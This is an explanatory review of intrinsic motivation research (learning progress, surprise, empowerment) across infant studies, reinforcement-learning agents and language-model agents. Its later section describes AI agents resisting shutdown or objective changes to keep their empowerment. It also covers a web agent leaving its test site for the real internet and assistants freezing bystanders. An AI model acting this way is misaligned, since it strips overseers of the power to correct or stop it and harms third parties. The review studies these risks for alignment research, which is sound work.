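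The formula for learning progress is also in dispute. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose counting changes in either direction, so that a learner would also be drawn to things it is getting worse at. They call for new experiments to distinguish between the versions.

About 64% of people who mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out families they got wrong. People who were told to learn and expected a test learned somewhat more overall, but they made 37% of their guesses on the random family, compared with 23% for those without a goal.

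Younger children show some of the same tendencies. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 87 children guess where cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. When children switched characters, they tended to choose one that was newer to them or on which they could expect more learning progress. The size of the expected error made no clear difference. However, the children as a group didn't get better at the game, which means many of them had little progress to guide their choices.

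### What holds an infant's attention

Researchers can study what holds infants' attention by recording when they look away. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a series of boxes. Each box opened repeatedly and sometimes revealed a toy. A statistical model estimated the probability $p$ of each outcome from the earlier openings, and the researchers measured surprise as $-\log_2 p$. Infants were most likely to look away when an outcome was very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits of surprise, or a probability of 42%. The effect was small, but it was larger in a second experiment with 30 infants and three boxes at a time.

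A preference for moderate surprise is not necessarily a preference for learning, because the robot arm's random disc would satisfy it indefinitely. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026) cites evidence that rhesus monkeys also have this preference, so it can't by itself explain why children learn so much more than monkeys do.

de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, separated surprise from learning. They showed eight-month-olds a shape that kept reappearing in one of four places, usually the same one. An appearance in an unusual place is always surprising, but it provides little information once the infant has seen enough to know how often this happens. Infants looked longer when an appearance provided more information, while surprise had no clear effect.

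The researchers also tested 60 of these children at three and a half, to see whether the infants most sensitive to information later had higher IQs. This is perhaps the nearest human counterpart to the claim that early exploration helps with later tasks. Using their preregistered linear model, they found no relationship. They did find one with a more flexible curve, but it came mainly from the 20 most sensitive children. Even a firm correlation would not show that curiosity had raised the children's IQs.

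### Are learning causes and gaining control the same activity?

*Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (Gopnik, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect children to seek control. Gopnik, a psychologist who also worked on the Crafter and star-machine studies, argues that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that gaining empowerment makes its causal model more accurate.

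The argument starts from the *interventionist* account of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can start a storm by moving the needle. Causes are therefore things that can be used to produce effects. Empowerment measures how reliably an agent's actions produce different effects. An agent can increase its empowerment by discovering how the world works, as scientists do, or by changing the world, as engineers do. For example, designing a car's accelerator pedal creates a new causal link.

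Gopnik finds early signs of this in experiments from the 1970s, in which a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile. Babies as young as three months varied their kicks and watched the results. In these and similar experiments, they kept going even when they hardly looked at the mobile any more. They smiled when the mobile responded to them, but not when it moved independently of them.

The argument works less well for things nobody can control. The moon causes the tides, but no one can move the moon. Gopnik replies that the intervention only has to be conceivable. This defends the account of causation but not the link with empowerment, which counts only what the agent can actually do. Sailors do gain control by learning about tides, because they can choose when to leave harbour. But they can do this by predicting the tides from a table, and knowing that the moon causes them gives no further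 control.

Learning the truth can also lower an agent's estimate of its own control. Suppose a child believes that the slots on the random star machine determine the sizes. Her estimated empowerment is then 1.58 bits. When she discovers that the sizes are random, her causal model improves and the estimate drops to zero. A reward for higher estimated empowerment would penalise this discovery, but a reward for improving the estimate, like the one Becker-Ehmck and colleagues used, would not.

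A learner can also control something without fully knowing what causes what, as with the switch that starts both the lamp and the fan in the robot arm's room.

Prediction and control are separate in young children too. Yiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car into a block, which made a light come on. When asked to turn on the light, the children pushed the car into the block. If the car had moved by itself, they looked towards the light in anticipation but did not try pushing the car. Children start to try this at around four. This fits Gopnik's view that children first learn about causes through actions, their own or other people's. It also suggests that an agent trained only to predict video might still have to learn how to cause the events it can predict.

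### Where the comparison with childhood breaks down

Infants have specific biases as well as a general wish to learn. Kidd and colleagues mention inborn biases towards faces and speech, and used neutral objects to keep such preferences out of their results. The order in which infants learn also depends on how their bodies develop. A baby can reach for a rattle months before she can walk to the stairs, whereas a robot arm has its full strength and reach on its first day.

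Caregivers partly fill the role that the proposal gives to intrinsic rewards. Adults exaggerate and vary their movements when they show things to infants, and *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration* (2022) reports that the variation attracts infants' attention. de Boer and colleagues cite a study in which infants' pointing predicted a larger vocabulary later when a caregiver answered it with words, while unanswered gestures were associated with a smaller one. Curious infants may therefore learn more in part because adults respond to their curiosity.

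Children also pursue goals from birth, such as food and comfort, and Oudeyer's baby wanted the sweets before he could stand. Their development looks more like training with intrinsic and task rewards together than like task-free pre-training followed by tasks.

People often set goals even when they play. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what people said to themselves while playing Crafter. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who voiced goals more often, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). How often they asked questions was not related to their achievements. The sample is tiny, but the result fits agents that set their own goals better than agents that only follow a curiosity reward.

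Researchers can use human studies to help choose which objectives to try and in what order, such as variety before control. These studies can't show that an objective produces general ability, because nobody can raise a group of children without curiosity for comparison. With machines, researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. When Keller and colleagues did this, curiosity rewards ranked first and the family of rewards that includes empowerment ranked last. In Crafter, however, empowerment correlated with people's success and information gain did not.

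The two results may be compatible, since people come to a new game with years of experience of how things work. They may therefore need a reward for learning to predict less than agents do, and benefit more from looking for control. Ji and colleagues cite the research on children as a motivation for SEE, but their agents started without that experience. A fairer comparison would first give agents a good world model of similar games, then test which reward helps them most in a new one.

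## Language-model agents

The agents that learned to play Crafter from scratch started with no information about wood or tools. A large language model is a network trained on enormous amounts of text, which gives it a good deal of information about both before it takes its first action. Its training also follows the order the proposal recommends, since developers first train it to predict text and only later to follow instructions and complete tasks.

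In the first stage, the model reads text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and learns to predict the next. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is a token, $x_{<i}$ is all the text before it and θ stands for the network's weights. The formula contains no task.

Text prediction can teach a model both how the world behaves and how to act in it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes this precise by dividing a text into observations $o$ and actions $a$. If $h_t$ is the history so far and $g$ the goal, predicting the text amounts to learning

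$$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,g)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,g)$$

A language model learns both a policy, which predicts actions, and a world model, which predicts their results, using one network and one loss. Suppose a story says that Anna wanted a spoon, so she pulled the drawer, but it stuck. Predicting that she pulled the drawer trains the policy, and predicting that it stuck trains the world model.

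### What text leaves out

The proposal's agent chooses its own experience, but a language model in its first stage of training does not. Developers assemble the text, and the model's predictions do not affect what it reads next. Most of the text also describes what people did, not what the model did. The model might have pushed Anna's drawer instead of pulling it, but the story does not show what would have happened then.

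Csaky argues that models trained this way have an almost superhuman memory for patterns in text but only a weak connection to action, which makes their failures hard to anticipate. This weak connection is easy to see in small models. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, chose actions that were impossible in the current situation 43% of the time in ALFWorld, a text-based household game.

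### Early Experience: trying the actions the expert didn't take

Developers often teach language agents to act by *imitation learning*, in which the model learns to reproduce an expert's action in each recorded situation. The agent never finds out what its own mistakes would have led to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, added that information without adding a reward:

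1. They took each state $s_i$ from a set of expert demonstrations.
2. From that state, they carried out several actions $a_i^j$ that the expert had not chosen, and recorded the states $s_i^j$ that followed.
3. They trained the model to predict those outcomes, along with the outcomes of the expert's actions.
4. They trained the same model to imitate the expert.
5. Where the environment could check success, they continued with reinforcement learning.

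The loss in step 3 is ordinary text prediction, because the states are written in words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(s_i^j\mid s_i,a_i^j)$$

An agent learning to book flights, for example, would learn to predict the error message that follows an invalid date. In ALFWorld, adding eight actions per state to the 21,031 expert steps produced 189,279 examples. Zhang and colleagues call this training *implicit world modelling* because the knowledge is stored in the policy's own weights, not in a separate simulator. They also tested *self-reflection*, in which the model compares the outcomes, explains in writing why the expert's action was better, and trains on both the explanation and the action.

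The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three models tested in all eight environments. None of these agents had received a reward yet.

| Environment | No further training | Imitation | World modelling, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0% | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments) | 3.1% | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
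| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0% | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0% | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| SearchQA (search questions, F1 score) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0% | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation alone with every model in every environment, with the same amount of training. A control experiment suggests that seeing the outcomes helped. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing the outcomes of the alternatives, its success rate fell below that of plain imitation, to 74.2% in ALFWorld and 25.0% in WebShop.

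Three environments also had out-of-domain tests. For BFCLv3, these took away a tool or a piece of information that the agent needed, or buried the relevant facts in irrelevant data. The results for the same Llama model were uneven:

| Out-of-domain test | Imitation | World modelling, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| BFCLv3 | 6.7% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
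| SearchQA (F1 score) | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

In ALFWorld, world modelling raised scores by 15 points out of domain and 5 points on familiar tasks, which fits the claim that it makes agents more robust. It helped less in BFCLv3, where no combination of model and method scored above 14%. Knowing what usually follows an action may be of little use when the tool for that action is missing.

The advantage remained after reinforcement learning. After the same amount of training with a task reward, the Llama model reached 91.4% in WebShop if it had started with world modelling and 80.5% if it had started with imitation alone. A copy trained on the task reward directly after text training reached 0.8%.

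This follows the proposal's order of training, except that the agent did not decide where to explore. It only took one step away from an expert's path, and in ALFWorld the extra actions were chosen at random from those available. The method does reduce the need for experts, since it beat imitation of the full set of demonstrations with an eighth of the demonstrations in WebShop and half in ALFWorld.

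### Learning how the environment works without an expert

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, or RWML, uses no demonstrations. The model attempts each training task several times. For each step of these attempts, it reasons about the situation and the action, then writes a prediction of what happens next. A separate network converts the predicted and actual texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with a task reward comes afterwards.

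The table compares success rates in ALFWorld and in τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer-service problems with software tools. "Copying outcomes" means training on the same recordings to reproduce the exact wording of what happened.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, out of domain | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| Copying outcomes | 3.1% | 2.1% | 27.9% |
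| RWML | 34.4% | 29.2% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 82.1% | 79.2% | 38.0% |
| Copying outcomes, then task reward | 76.2% | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task reward | 86.7% | 90.1% | 43.7% |

In τ²-bench, learning to predict improved agents as much as learning from the task reward. In ALFWorld, it helped much less on its own, but it added 11 points to out-of-domain performance when training on the task reward followed. Another control group, trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting, hardly improved, so the benefit came from prediction.

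The attempts were already recorded, so the model could not raise its reward by seeking out dull situations. Something like the dark-room problem still appeared, because many of the small model's actions in ALFWorld were impossible and their outcomes were easy to predict. The researchers therefore discarded about nine in ten of the easiest examples. Without this filter, success in ALFWorld fell to about 3%. Leaving out the filter did little damage when they used scripted attempts with no impossible actions.

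Tasks still guided the agent's exploration, because it followed the training instructions even though nobody scored its attempts. RWML's results also depended on the model's existing knowledge. On τ²-bench, Qwen2.5-7B had difficulty using what it learned to make better decisions, while two stronger models improved substantially.

### Which outcomes are worth predicting?

Training to copy outcomes made RWML's comparison agents worse at acting. Zhang and colleagues had found the same training useful, probably because their agents then imitated thousands of expert steps. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed this training with only 32 demonstrations, and a small model's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 12.0% to 3.1%.

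They blame the choice of what to predict. If our robot arm shuts a cup in the drawer, the next camera picture shows a closed drawer. A model can predict that picture perfectly without learning that the cup is still inside, which the arm needs to know when someone asks for the cup.

Their alternative bases the training text on the agent's own uncertainty. In each situation, the agent writes three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A search finds relevant steps in the recordings, including those of other attempts. A second language model uses these steps to correct the beliefs and answer the questions, and the agent trains on the resulting text. With 32 demonstrations, this raised success in ALFWorld to 24.7%. After reinforcement learning, the agent reached 83.1%, compared with 76.8% for an agent that had first learned to predict observations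 and 74.0% for one that had done neither. Human raters found that the recordings supported only 70% of a small sample of the generated texts.

These questions help the agent make a decision it already has to make, although asking them resembles curiosity. The result is therefore some evidence against training on prediction without a task, at least for small models with little spare capacity.

Researchers also disagree about whether prediction needs its own stage. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that some methods use a separate stage out of concern that the prediction and task objectives will interfere if trained together. *EnvRL* (2026) trains on both at once. Its agents learn to predict the next state and to infer which action led from one state to another while they learn from the task reward. The weight on the prediction and inference objectives shrinks over time.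 *WMLLM* (2026) combines the two approaches for optimisation problems. Its model first studies recorded outcomes, then predicts the result of each solution it proposes, and the prediction error becomes part of its training signal. Agents can also use prediction after training. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent drafts an action, reads a prediction of the next state and revises the draft.

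### Learning progress over goals stated in language

An agent can measure its progress at opening one drawer by trying repeatedly, but it can't do this for every goal that can be stated in words. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had a language model estimate its own progress, even on goals it had never tried.

The method trains a copy of the agent's language model to read a goal $g$ and output the probability $C_\theta(g)$ that the agent will achieve it. The training data are the agent's recent successes and failures. The algorithm also keeps earlier versions of this estimator, and calculates progress as

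$$\widehat{ALP}(g)=\big|C_{\theta_t}(g)-C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\big|$$

where $\theta_{t-N}$ are the weights from $N$ updates ago. The vertical bars count changes in either direction, as Chartouny and colleagues propose.

If the arm practises putting the red block in the box and its success rate rises from 20% to 50%, the estimator should also raise its prediction for the blue block, because it represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways. The arm then has an estimate of its progress with the blue block before touching it. Older methods either treat the two goals as unrelated or need a person to group them.

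Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, uses water to grow plants, and feeds plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, for instance because the scene contained no water. Only 0.1% of the goals involved growing a carnivore, so an agent choosing goals at random would practise one about once in a thousand episodes.

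Over 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made goal groups to reach 90% success in all four categories. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore category. An agent that used expert-made groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which the agent could quickly learn to avoid.

The estimator's predicted success rates for goals held back from training were off by 11 percentage points on average, close to the 9-point error of the method that used expert-made groups. Its error was much larger for carnivores, at 30 points. The researchers also tested replacing all the goals partway through training. If the agent was already making progress on some kind of goal, MAGELLAN adapted faster than the other methods without expert-made groups and about as fast as the method that used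 them. If progress had stopped on every kind of goal, MAGELLAN had no advantage, because it had no progress to generalise from.

The language model had only 248 million weights, and Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world. The agent also picked its goals from a fixed list and received its success signal from the game. MAGELLAN therefore solves the problem of choosing what to practise next, but leaves open how to generate goals and check whether they have been met.

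### Estimating a language agent's empowerment

Empowerment is hard to calculate in text because the same situation can have countless descriptions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed EELMA, which estimates effective empowerment from recordings of an agent at work. The quantity is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s_*\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_*\mid s_t)}\right]$$

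where $s_*$ is the state at a random later time. This resembles one of the empowerment rewards that Keller and colleagues tested, but it looks more than one step ahead. EELMA converts each text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of one situation end up close together. It then trains two scores for how well a later observation fits an earlier one, one that takes the action into account and one that does not. The average difference between them is the estimate.

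In two puzzles small enough for the true values to be calculated, the estimates ranked states almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). Agents that reasoned step by step had far more empowerment than agents that did not, with 0.19 bits compared with 0.01 in a grid world.

Song and colleagues expected empowerment to track success across varied tasks. A guarantee similar to the one from Ji, Levine and colleagues supports this, but it also requires rewards to be spread evenly over states. Real tasks need not meet that condition, and the results were mixed:

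| Test | How empowerment related to task reward |
|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | No clear relationship |
| WebArena: all four combined | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Same ranking of three models |
| τ-bench: retail | Reversed ranking |

In the retail test, where the models completed only 3 to 7% of tasks, the smaller ones tried to use tools that did not exist and got various error messages. They scored highly because their actions determined which message appeared, much like the arm with its useless dial. On the Reddit tasks, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, where it had many new options but achieved little.

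The estimate may be more useful for spotting important moments. Song and colleagues altered a shop's website so that the agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use the administration pages. Typing correct credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing wrong ones scored −0.09 (negative values are an artefact of the method). EELMA produced this difference without being given any information that logging in mattered. So far, researchers have used EELMA only to measure agents, and the experiments don't show what would happen if developers trained a language agent to raise its score.

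### If imitation works so well, why add intrinsic rewards?

The most capable agents of 2026 learned first by predicting human writing and then by training on tasks, with little intrinsic reward. Their success supports training on prediction before tasks. It also suggests that an agent can become very general without curiosity, learning progress or empowerment, which is the most serious challenge to the proposal.

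The experiments with small models suggest the same conclusion. In ALFWorld, a task reward raised overall success from 13% to 81%, and training on prediction beforehand added only another 7 percentage points. The agents that learned from their own actions also started from a language model trained on human text, and RWML worked better when that model was stronger.

One answer is that language models benefited from human curiosity. Someone had to wonder what happens to ice in a warm room before anyone could write it down, and a model that reads the result doesn't need to repeat the experiment. On this view, intrinsic rewards should matter most for learning things people have rarely recorded, such as which drawer sticks in the arm's room. The comparison is also far from controlled, because developers have put far more computing power into language models than into agents with intrinsic rewards.

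In 2025, David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly that AI was entering an "era of experience", in which agents would learn mainly from their own interactions instead of from human data. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a bridge to that era, which they define by environments that can supply a reliable reward. Such a reward is usually a task reward. Sceptics of human data therefore need not support intrinsic rewards, since agents could learn almost everything from experience while pursuing goals that someone else set.

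Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, may be an example. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors value the company at $5 billion and that it wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. One of those systems, AlphaGo, learned from winning and losing. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer of reinforcement-learning "superlearners".

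Sutton's plans are closer to the proposal. In July 2026 he founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they reason that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant correction. Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence.

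Sutton's design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge", where an *option* is a skill that lasts for many steps. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report on a talk by Sutton, describes how it should work. The agent picks out features of its situation, makes bringing about each one a goal, and learns a skill for achieving it. Its world model then predicts the results of whole skills, which lets it plan in large steps. Sutton wants such a model to predict things like whether taking a certain job would make someone happy, and considers simulating low-level physics far too narrow an aim. An agent built this way would set its own goals and seek control over its surroundings, but it would also have an ordinary reward. Sutton acknowledged that nobody can build it yet, and said that general AI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years.

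## Empowerment, power-seeking and proposals for aligned agents

Safety researchers have long worried about agents that seek control over their surroundings. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. A machine that makes paper clips and one that cures diseases can both do more with money and computing power, and neither can do anything once switched off. Researchers call these *instrumental goals* because they serve some further purpose, and the tendency to share them is called *instrumental convergence*.

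An ordinary agent has to discover that gathering resources and staying switched on are useful for its task, but empowerment rewards the agent for them directly. Suppose the robot arm has 2.32 bits of empowerment while it is running and none when it is off, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off. Blocking the switch would raise its expected empowerment from 2.09 bits to 2.32. SEE's agents showed a mild form of this tendency when they gathered materials and learned to survive attacks without any task reward.

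Other agents can also reduce an agent's control. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, an elastic cord joined the tips of two motorised pendulums, and each acted to gain control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the cord held the weaker one back. The stronger pendulum received no reward for restraining the weaker one. Pendulums of similar strength could both reach the top, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum.

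The danger depends on how far ahead an agent looks and how much its world model covers. A robot arm whose empowerment covers only the next second has no reason to stop someone from unplugging it tomorrow, and one whose world model leaves out its off switch could protect the switch only by accident. But researchers need longer horizons and better models to make empowerment more useful.

An agent trained only on tasks, without empowerment, might also seek power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Alexander Turner and others suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. The important questions for the proposal are how much empowerment training adds to this risk and whether the effect lasts.

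### Do early drives last?

If engineers keep empowerment in the final objective, the agent will always have an incentive to keep its options open. Like any intrinsic bonus that persists, this incentive can outweigh the task reward. A robot arm told to tidy up blocks might leave them out, because shutting them in their box would reduce its options.

If the engineers remove the empowerment reward before task training, the arm no longer earns reward for options it doesn't need, but it may still have the habit of collecting them. Later skills may depend on that habit, so removing it could damage them. A capable agent that still valued its options might also do its tasks well in order to protect them, and task training would then have no errors to correct. But networks forget, and task training discourages any detour that reduces reward.

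Some effects of early training can outlast the reward that produced them. In an experiment by Rajeswar and colleagues, an arm that kept its exploration policy did worse on its tasks than an arm with a new policy, even after 100,000 frames of task training. Mantiuk and colleagues found that the choice of intrinsic reward still affected agents' performance after they had replaced it with a task reward. Neither experiment tested whether an agent would give up task reward to gain options. Researchers could test this by training an agent on empowerment and then on tasks, placing an unneeded tool or an off switch within its reach, and comparing its behaviour with that of an agent never trained on empowerment. They would also have to vary the amount of task training, since a habit that remains after 100,000 frames may disappear by 100 million.

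Keller and colleagues discarded the policy and critic and kept only the world model. This should lower the risk, because a model that predicts how blocks slide does not favour any outcome. However, the agent loses its learned skills, and engineers can't separate the policy from the world model in a language model, where one network serves as both.

### Cannell's proposal: from self-empowerment to empowering people

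Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, regards instrumental convergence as partly good news. If nearly everyone benefits from having more options, an AI could help people by giving them options, whatever their goals. His proposal has four steps:

1. The agent starts by seeking its own empowerment, with curiosity as a means to it. This teaches it to control its body and explore.
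2. Its world model comes to include other agents. Its model of itself serves as a template for them, which it revises as it learns how they differ.
3. Designers connect these models to the agent's objective. When the agent imagines a future, it now estimates the empowerment of the people in it instead of its own.
4. By the end of this development, the agent chooses the plans that it expects to give other people the most empowerment.

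Cannell suggests making the connection through *correlation-guided proxy matching*. For example, designers might build in a crude detector for signs of distress in a face. The agent would learn which part of its world model tends to be active when the detector responds, and that part would take over the detector's role. Alternatively, researchers could inspect a trained network, find its models of other people and build them into the next agent's objective. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes testing such agents in simulated worlds. The agents would not know their world was simulated, and would eventually face a choice between saving and destroying it.

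Cannell argues that an AI need not learn human values in detail, because the best plans for different goals coincide more the further ahead we look. Suppose Anna wants to play the cello and Ben wants to build boats. Both will need health, money, knowledge and free time, so an AI can help them for years without knowing who wants what. Human values may also change a great deal over the long term, and Cannell thinks it would be riskier to fix today's values in an AI than to give people the means to pursue whatever they come to value.

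Cannell accepts that convergence also has a serious drawback, because people might be unable to tell a helpful AI from a selfish one by what it said or did. An AI that wanted to help people would first gather knowledge and resources for itself, just as a selfish one would, so that it could help them more. Cannell therefore relies on simulated tests and on inspecting the networks.

### Byrnes's objections and Cannell's replies

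Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, challenged the proposal in the discussion below Cannell's essay and in later exchanges. One disagreement is whether human values reduce to empowerment. Cannell thinks evolution gave people drives such as curiosity and fun because these approximate a drive for empowerment, and that sex is the main exception. Byrnes replies that people want fun for its own sake, even if the desire evolved because it led to power.

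Byrnes also doubts that infants can calculate what will empower them. Lock picks may be useful in a city but useless on a mountain, and a newborn knows far less than an adult about where it will end up. Cannell answers that the calculation need only reflect what the infant knows so far, and that artificial agents seeking options have learned to walk without an innate drive to do so. The study of star machines by Yiu and colleagues is weak evidence against him, because children choosing a machine to play with showed no preference for the one they could control. But even if Cannell is right about the origin of human drives, people might not be content with empowerment alone.

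Byrnes is more worried about the shift to other people's empowerment, because an idea of empowerment learned from everyday examples may be too vague to guide a powerful AI. He has such an idea himself, but can't say how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He would rather write down a formula and train the AI on many worked examples. Cannell replies that he does not rely on a learned idea, because empowerment would be the agent's core objective.

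The objective must still be directed at people. Byrnes points out that someone who feels bad about another person's helplessness can get rid of the feeling by helping, but also by avoiding the thought or no longer seeing that person as someone who matters. A built-in distress signal could fail in the same ways. Cannell agrees that the problem is fundamental and calls proxy matching his best vague guess at how the brain solves it. He adds that a selfish AI would also have to locate itself in its world model.

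Finding people and their interests is probably harder for an agent than finding its own body. It can find its body by checking what responds to its commands, but it has no equally simple test for people and their interests. The order of training also makes failure dangerous. Until the shift is complete, the agent is the kind of self-empowering agent that safety researchers fear. Changing its objective would threaten its future control, so it would have a reason to resist if it understood that the change was coming.

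The last disagreement is about values that empowerment leaves out. People want to use their power as well as have it. Suppose Anna has saved enough for any one of eight holidays, which gives her 3 bits of choice. Once she has paid for one, she has 0 bits. An AI trained to maximise her options would therefore score higher if she never went, and might score higher if she didn't want to go.

Cannell accepts that long-term empowerment favours saving over spending. He suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the person's and using learned human values for the short term. He has also suggested that the AI maximise people's empowerment as of a set date, such as 2048, so that its objective would not depend on how they used that empowerment afterwards. Byrnes agrees that this would remove the conflict over spending, but says that before 2048 the AI could still make Anna care less about music and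 friends and more about money. Cannell replies that an advanced AI could more easily create wealth for her than turn her into someone better at creating it.

This may be true of wealth, but Byrnes argues that the values furthest from empowerment also determine what kind of future we get. Cannell himself expects that optimising only for empowerment might eventually strip away some human values, though not most of them. If an AI has to learn human values to protect those, Cannell's proposal can reduce how much the AI must learn about what people want, but can't replace that learning.

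### Experiments on empowering others

Cannell cites an early experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an artificial assistant tried to maximise the number of states another agent could reach. It opened a door without any information about what the other agent wanted. With a long planning horizon, it also moved aside to let the other agent enter a narrow tunnel with a large reward at the end. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have had few options inside.

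*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* includes similar tests. When one pendulum worked to empower the other, the other could reach the top even though its motor was too weak to get it there alone. In a simulated flock where each of 125 agents sought control over its own direction, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. When 99 agents instead worked to empower a single leader, they gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's, aligning with each other while the leader moved against them.

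Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Such assistants often write a long passage that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to repair. The researchers wanted theirs to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer had a real choice. They took programs that people had written, used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was, and trained the assistant on the longest continuation that satisfied

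$$-\log_2\hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{program so far})<\eta$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the estimated probability and η is a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.65 and 0.13. With η at 1 bit, the probability must stay above one half, so the assistant learns to stop after three words.

In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The method needs no user ratings or information about users' goals. But it uses predictability as a stand-in for empowerment, so the result may show mainly that programmers like assistants that stop before they start guessing.

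### When helping one person harms another

An assistant can empower its user by taking options away from someone else. Yang and colleagues studied this in grids of 5 by 5 cells containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They measured the harm to the bystander as

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. The policy $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ acts at random. The researchers trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts per row.

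| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score about 50%, so most of these figures show that harm is common, not that it outweighs the benefits. The 96% figure is a much clearer sign of harm. Those assistants repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. The researchers think that assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to do this because their calculations assumed that the bystander moved at random. If so, this simplifying assumption protected the bystander, and a more accurate model of its behaviour might remove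 that protection.

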